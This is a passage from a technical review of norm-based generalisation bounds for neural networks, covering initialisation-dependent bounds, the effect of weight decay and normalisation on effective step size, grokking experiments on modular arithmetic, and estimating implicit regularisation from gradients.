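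The distance also fits the theory better, because gradient descent in linear regression ends at the exact fit nearest to its starting point.

In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, however, the distance of the trained weights from their initial values ordered only 37% of pairs of networks correctly by generalisation gap, so networks whose weights moved further usually had smaller gaps. This was also true among networks trained without weight decay, so weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and away from their initial values, does not explain the result. The distance removes the dependence on width but not on the amount of training data.

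Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, combine the distance with a path norm. For a network with one hidden layer and a single output, their measure is

Σₕ |vₕ| · ‖uₕ − uₕ⁰‖,

where uₕ⁰ is the starting value of the weights into hidden unit h, and vₕ is the weight out of it. If the starting weights were zero, this would be Σₕ|vₕ|·‖uₕ‖, the smallest weight-decay penalty that rescaling the units can give. It adds up absolute values, so it differs from the path norm of Jiang and colleagues, which adds up squares.

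Earlier bounds of this type multiply the Frobenius norm of the output weights by the Frobenius norm of the change in the input weights. Suppose there are 262,144 hidden units with output weights of 1/512 each, and training moves the input weights of one unit by a distance of 1. The product of the two norms is 1, but the new measure is 1/512. The two are equal if training moves every unit by the same distance, so the new measure improves most on the product when a few units account for most of the movement.

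Lei and Xie proved a bound in terms of this measure that depends only logarithmically on the width, with an added term for the functions the output weights can form from the randomly initialised units. The bound holds for any activation function with bounded slope, not just the ReLU. They also proved a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity that matches the upper bound up to a logarithmic factor when only the Frobenius norms are bounded.

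They tested the bound on telling ones from sevens in MNIST, with 13,007 training images, and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 10,000. The hidden layer had between 64 and 262,144 units for MNIST and up to 131,072 for CIFAR-10. The widest network had more than 200 million weights. With all constants included, the bound stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks, which none of the earlier bounds they compared it with did.

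This is real progress for bounds based on the size of the weights, but a bound below 1 can still be weak. On a task with two equally common classes, guessing gives an error of 50%, so a bound between 0.5 and 1 guarantees less than guessing does. Training could also stop once the training error was below 0.1, and it lasted at most 20 epochs on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. The weights had less time to move than in training that continues to an exact fit, where Nagarajan and Kolter saw the distances grow. The result covers only networks with one hidden layer.

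### How large the best current bounds are

Norm-based bounds remain extremely large for deep networks trained in the ordinary way. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) computed several bounds for a convolutional network on MNIST (0.50% test error) and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (5.84% test error). All the bounds below hold with 99% confidence.

| Type of bound | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
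|---|---|---|
| Based on the norms of the weights | 310 million % | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
| Based on dividing up the input space | 87% | 91% |
| Surrogate that depends on few training examples (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.9% | 57% |
| Surrogate with a short description (model compression) | 3.5% | 35% |
| Surrogate with random weights (PAC-Bayes) | 4.8% | 28% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset of the data | 1.8% | 17% |

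The true error is about 12 times higher on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but the norm-based bound is about 10¹³ times higher. Bazinet and colleagues attribute the bound's size to the cross-entropy loss, which drives up the weight norms.

The bounds in the last four rows, like the method of Negrea and colleagues, rely on a surrogate that is easier to analyse. Whenever the original network is wrong on an input, either the surrogate is also wrong or the two disagree, so the original's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate at which they disagree. Estimating that rate requires only unlabelled inputs that neither network has trained on. For these two tasks, Bazinet and colleagues set aside 20% of the training images left after removing a validation set. The method makes no assumption about how the original network was trained or how large its weights are.

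For the CIFAR-10 network with the short description, the bound on the surrogate's error is 20%, and its disagreement with the original network adds about 15 points, which gives the 35% in the table. The surrogate's test error is 15%, so much of the looseness comes from using a worse network as the surrogate.

The surrogate bounds are at least 60 million times smaller than the norm-based ones, but they explain less than their size suggests. The smallest comes from training a surrogate on a random part of the data and testing it on the rest, which is ordinary held-out testing. For the compression bound, the surrogate is first trained on half of the CIFAR-10 training set, and the bound penalises only what it then learns from the remaining images, which came to about 30 bytes. Bazinet and colleagues note that the surrogate improved only marginally, if at all, in this second stage. Neither bound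 identifies a property of the original network that makes it generalise.

A method that Dziugaite and Roy proposed in 2025 comes closer to an explanation. According to Bazinet and colleagues, it prunes a trained network to find a smaller "teacher" with low error, then derives a PAC-Bayes bound. The teacher resembles the narrow one in the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues, and the method measures simplicity by the size of the teacher instead of the size of the weights. It works only for networks with gated activations and skip connections.

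Surrogates can also give bounds for language models, though much weaker ones. Bazinet and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT and GPT-2 to classify product reviews as positive or negative, and measured the error with a loss that cannot exceed 0.18. The bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT, whose test loss was 0.012, and 0.152 for GPT-2, whose test loss was 0.010. GPT-2 had the lower test loss but the higher bound, so even a non-vacuous bound can rank two networks in the wrong order.

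## What happens when the norm is changed on purpose

Experiments that change the norm while keeping the data fixed can help test whether a small norm causes good predictions. They give better evidence than ranking networks by their norms, which cannot show causation. Weight decay is the most common way to change the norm, but it alters the course of training as well as the final size of the weights.

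### Weight decay in image classifiers

Neyshabur and colleagues found in 2014 that weight decay improved their small networks only slightly. Larger image classifiers benefit more from it, but apparently not because their final weights are smaller.

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Some runs began with large steps and others with small ones, and after 250 epochs every run switched to a step size of 0.001. Runs with the same weight decay then reached the same training loss and parameter norm but different test errors, and only runs that had begun with large steps reached the lowest error.

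D'Angelo and colleagues compare networks trained with the same weight decay and show that two networks can have equal norms and equal training losses and still generalise differently. They conclude that the norm of the final weights is inconsequential, which goes a little further than the experiment supports.

D'Angelo and colleagues' explanation involves the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which is proportional to the slope of the loss on each example. For the logistic loss, this slope is 0.047 at a margin of 3 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. Without weight decay, the weights and margins keep growing and the noise shrinks toward zero. Weight decay combined with large steps stops the growth, so the noise persists. They conjecture that this noise acts like a penalty on the network's Jacobian, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the weights.

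They did not prove this, but their measurements fit it. On Tiny-ImageNet, test error depended mainly on the product of step size and weight decay, and it was lowest when the product was about 0.005. The Jacobian shrank steadily as the product grew.

Weight decay also helped when there was no generalisation gap to close. In another experiment, they trained ResNet-18 on between 10,000 and 5 million images, for the same number of steps each time. With 5 million images, the network saw each image about once, so it could not memorise them, but weight decay still lowered the test error slightly.

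### Normalisation layers and the effective step size

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. Batch normalisation computes the scale across the examples in the batch, and layer normalisation computes it across the units in the layer. If we multiply the weights θ feeding into such a layer by c > 0, the normalisation divides c out, so the loss L satisfies L(cθ) = L(θ). This property is called scale invariance.

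Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives c∇L(cθ) = ∇L(θ), so larger weights have smaller gradients. Let r = ‖θ‖, and let u = θ/r be the direction of the weights. A gradient descent step is then

θ − η∇L(θ) = r·[u − (η/r²)∇L(u)].

Only the direction of these weights affects the predictions, and it changes as if the weights had norm 1 and the step size were η/r², where r is their actual norm. This quantity is the effective step size. With η = 0.1, it is 0.001 at norm 10 and 0.004 at norm 5. Halving the norm therefore quadruples the effective step size without changing any prediction. For optimisers such as Adam, whose steps do not shrink with the gradient, the effective step size is η/r.

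The same calculation explains why the product of step size and weight decay matters. Differentiating L(cθ) = L(θ) with respect to c at c = 1 gives θ·∇L(θ) = 0, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights and every gradient step lengthens them. If g is the length of ∇L(u), a step adds η²g²/r² to r². Weight decay of strength λ, which multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, subtracts about 2ηλr² from r². The two effects balance when r⁴ = ηg²/(2λ), and the effective step size is then √(2ηλ)/g.

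Rescaling the weights of a layer followed by normalisation does not change the network's function, so the layer's raw norm cannot measure complexity. The final layer is usually an exception, since no normalisation follows it and the size of its weights still sets the size of the class scores.

D'Angelo and colleagues prefer their noise explanation because many networks are only partly scale-invariant. The two explanations are compatible, and in both, weight decay works by changing how the network trains.

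### Weight decay in language models

Language models usually see each piece of text about once, so they have little opportunity to memorise it. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on web text and found a generalisation gap close to zero even without weight decay. Weight decay still lowered the final training loss, although the developers of GPT-3 had described it as a small amount of regularisation.

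To find out why, they recorded the effective step size, η/‖θ‖, throughout the runs with weight decay. They then trained without weight decay, adjusting η so that the effective step size followed the same course. The whole loss curve matched that of the runs with weight decay. In this setting, then, the benefit came from the ratio of step size to norm, and a different step-size schedule could replace weight decay.

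The replacement worked only with 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that reduces the computing resources needed for training, all three runs without weight decay diverged when they used longer text passages and a step size of 0.001. Weight decay prevented this. D'Angelo and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no truly large-scale experiments, so the result may not fully carry over to models thousands of times larger.

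### Delayed generalisation on modular arithmetic

Weight decay has an especially large effect on small networks that learn modular arithmetic. The task is to predict the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. For p = 97 there are 9,409 pairs (a, b), and the network trains on some of them. It soon fits these pairs but predicts the others badly. Much later, often after thousands more steps, its accuracy on the other pairs rises quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this grokking.

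*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports a sweep over weight decay strengths for p = 97, with ten runs at each. The table shows selected results.

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Average steps to generalise | Squared norm on fitting the training data | Squared norm later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
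| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 |

With weight decay between 0.1 and 1.0, every run generalised as its norm fell, and stronger decay made runs generalise sooner. With weaker decay, the norm stayed high and no run generalised. Very strong decay kept the weights so small that most runs failed.

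### Fitting first and shrinking later

One explanation is that weight decay acts too slowly to affect the early fit. For example, suppose gradient flow starts at (3, 0) in the two-weight model with input (1, 2) and label 5, with weight decay λ = 0.001. The training error falls like e^(−10t), so by t = 1 the weights are close to the exact fit (3.4, 0.8).

Only weight decay acts on the part of the weights perpendicular to (1, 2), which shrinks like e^(−λt). The weights therefore drift along the line of exact fits towards the smallest one, (1, 2), and take until t ≈ 693 to cover half the distance. As they drift, the prediction for the new input (1, 0) moves from 3.4 towards 1. Long after the training error has vanished, the test error falls if the true rule is y = x₁ + 2x₂ and rises if it is y = 5x₁.

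Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that a wide class of models trains in two phases as the weight decay λ approaches zero. The weights first follow gradient flow without weight decay until they reach a set of minima. Then, at times of order 1/λ, they move along this set in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. They move towards KKT points of the problem of minimising the norm within the set, which need not be the smallest-norm solutions.

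The theorem concerns only optimisation and does not imply that test error improves, although it did in one experiment. Boursier and colleagues filled in a 20×20 matrix of rank 3 from half of its entries, using two factors of width 10 and λ = 0.001. The training loss was close to zero by about t = 1, but the completed matrix was wrong and had many large singular values. From about t = 100, all but three of these singular values began to decay, and by about t = 10,000 the completed matrix matched the true one.

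Weight decay thus adds a preference for a small trace norm, which gradient flow alone can lack. But the theorem requires the weights to stay bounded without weight decay, which excludes Razin and Cohen's 2×2 example and classification with the logistic loss. It also requires smoothness, so it does not cover ReLU networks. In an experiment, however, a ReLU network with 100 hidden units showed the same two phases.

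Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks*, study gradient descent with finite steps, the squared loss and weight decay. They divide the inputs into cells, one around each training example, and trace a network's error to three sources: training data that represent the true function poorly within the cells, an imperfect fit to those data, and predictions that vary too much within a cell.

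Weight decay shrinks the bound on this variation by a factor of about 1 − 2ηλ per step, apart from some error terms. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, halving the bound takes about 35,000 steps, so a network can begin to generalise long after it fits the training data. One error term, which measures how far the network's blocks are from homogeneous, does not shrink with training. Wang and colleagues describe their account of grokking as qualitative, and their bounds do not predict when a particular network will generalise.

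### Holding the norm fixed

If a falling norm is necessary for the late improvement, preventing the fall should prevent the improvement. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, using a small fully connected network with p = 59. They first found that freely trained networks began to generalise at a norm of about 54.6. In new runs, they waited until the network had fitted its training data, then rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value.

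| Norm held at | Relative to free training | Median steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks generalised at every norm, except for a few runs at the highest norm that had not generalised within the 30,000-step limit. Up to a relative norm of 1.15, each additional 0.1 roughly doubled the delay before generalisation. Rescaling the weights once and then letting the norm change freely had little effect, because training soon restored the usual norm.

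This is the clearest evidence that the norm causes part of what happens in grokking, since nothing else differed between the runs. It is also evidence that the norm is not the full explanation, because in each run the norm was the same before and after the network generalised. The normalised margin could still have risen, since a larger margin lowers the training loss at a fixed norm.

The effect depends on the architecture. In a small attention model without layer normalisation, the delay grew about twice as steeply with the norm. With layer normalisation, holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed changed the delay by at most a factor of about two. On sparse parity, a task unrelated to modular arithmetic, the delay at high norms did not fully reappear.

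In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) attribute grokking to the effective step size instead. They trained a transformer with one attention block on addition with p = 117, using 20% of the pairs and no layer normalisation. Networks whose norm they periodically reset to its starting value generalised quickly and consistently. Networks whose norm was left free to change needed strong weight decay to do the same.

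The effective step size, η/‖θ‖, cannot explain all of the delays Truong and colleagues measured. Raising the norm from 46.4 to 71.0 lowered it by a factor of only 1.5 but delayed generalisation 19-fold. Changing η by a factor of eight changed the delay by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2. Without normalisation, a larger norm also enlarges the network's outputs, which may matter more.

Lyle and colleagues also found that a large effective step size was not always enough for generalisation. When they added layer normalisation, the networks with a fixed norm failed to generalise at all, because normalisation had made the inputs to the attention layer so large that the layer was hard to train. Applying weight decay to the normalisation layers' scale parameters fixed the problem.

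### Growing norms and other penalties

*When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks trained with Adam on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay. Their ℓ2 norm increased throughout training, but they still generalised after a delay, so grokking does not require a falling norm.

These cases are weaker evidence against the margin version of the ℓ2 explanation, because the normalised margin can rise while the weights grow. It rises slowly, which may explain the observation by Boursier and colleagues that generalisation tends to come later and less abruptly without weight decay. For networks trained with Adam, however, theory predicts a bias towards a small ℓ∞ norm.

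Penalties other than weight decay can produce grokking. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports it for networks trained on modular addition with an ℓ1 or trace-norm penalty. Weaker penalties delayed generalisation, just as weaker weight decay does. With the ℓ1 penalty, the ℓ2 norm increased even though the network generalised.

In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) prove for linear regression that whether a small norm helps depends on how well that norm suits the task. Their sharpest example has far more coefficients than training examples, a true rule with only a few non-zero coefficients, and noiseless labels. They use a family of norms that blend the ℓ1 norm with the largest absolute coefficient. The penalised solution recovers the true rule on one side of a threshold in the blend but predicts no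 better than a model that always outputs zero on the other, even though the training error is negligible on both sides.

Kur and colleagues also studied problems in which the numbers of coefficients and examples grow together. In these problems, the last small reduction in training error improved predictions more when the penalty was closer to ℓ1 than to ℓ2, and when the true rule had fewer non-zero coefficients. Their experiments on diagonal linear networks showed the same pattern.

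### Estimating the hidden penalty from gradients

Instead of changing the norm, one can try to measure whether training behaves as if it had a norm penalty. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, start from the fact that at a minimum of the loss plus a penalty R, the two gradients cancel:

−∇L(θ) = ∇R(θ).

If training ends where ∇L is not zero, we can look for a penalty R that would make the final weights a stationary point of L + R, so that −∇L = ∇R. For R = λ‖θ‖², the right-hand side is 2λθ, and the least-squares estimate of the penalty strength is λ = −θ·∇L/(2‖θ‖²).

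In the two-weight model, gradient descent from zero with step size 0.05 reaches w = (0.75, 1.5) after two steps. There −∇L is (2.5, 5) and 2w is (1.5, 3), so −∇L = λ(2w) with λ ≈ 1.67. Minimising the loss plus 1.67‖w‖² gives the same weights, so stopping after two steps is equivalent to adding that penalty. After a third step λ is 0.71, and it approaches zero as training continues.

Rudoler and colleagues tested the method on linear regression with 10 inputs, where theory gives the exact penalty equivalent to early stopping. This penalty is quadratic, penalises some directions more than others, and has 55 parameters. A single run supplies only 10 equations, so they combined runs on several datasets and recovered all 55 parameters. The method also recovered ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties that they had added to ReLU networks, except when the penalties were very weak or very strong.

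A good match between the gradients does not identify the true penalty. From a single early-stopped run, Rudoler and colleagues fitted a simpler penalty described by 10 numbers. This penalty differed from the one theory predicts, but retraining with it gave the same weights. A poor match does not rule a penalty out either, since noisy gradients or unfinished training can cause one.

The method also cannot detect implicit bias that determines which exact fit gradient descent reaches. The gradient is zero at both (1, 2) and (3.4, 0.8), so the estimated penalty is zero at either point. The method can measure a tendency to fit the training data less closely to keep the weights smaller.

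An ℓ2 penalty described dropout poorly. Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 networks on MNIST with dropout rates between 0 and 50%, and the best ℓ2 penalty explained only a small part of the remaining gradient. They then retrained ten networks that had used 30% dropout, starting each from its original initial weights and replacing dropout with its estimated penalty.

| Training | Median test accuracy |
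|---|---|
| Dropout | 98.345% |
| No dropout, no penalty | 97.86% |
| Estimated ℓ2 penalty instead of dropout | 97.85% |

The estimated penalties were around 10⁻⁹ and had no visible benefit. Dropout must therefore improve these networks in a way that this penalty does not capture. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that dropout narrows the generalisation gap while increasing the norm.
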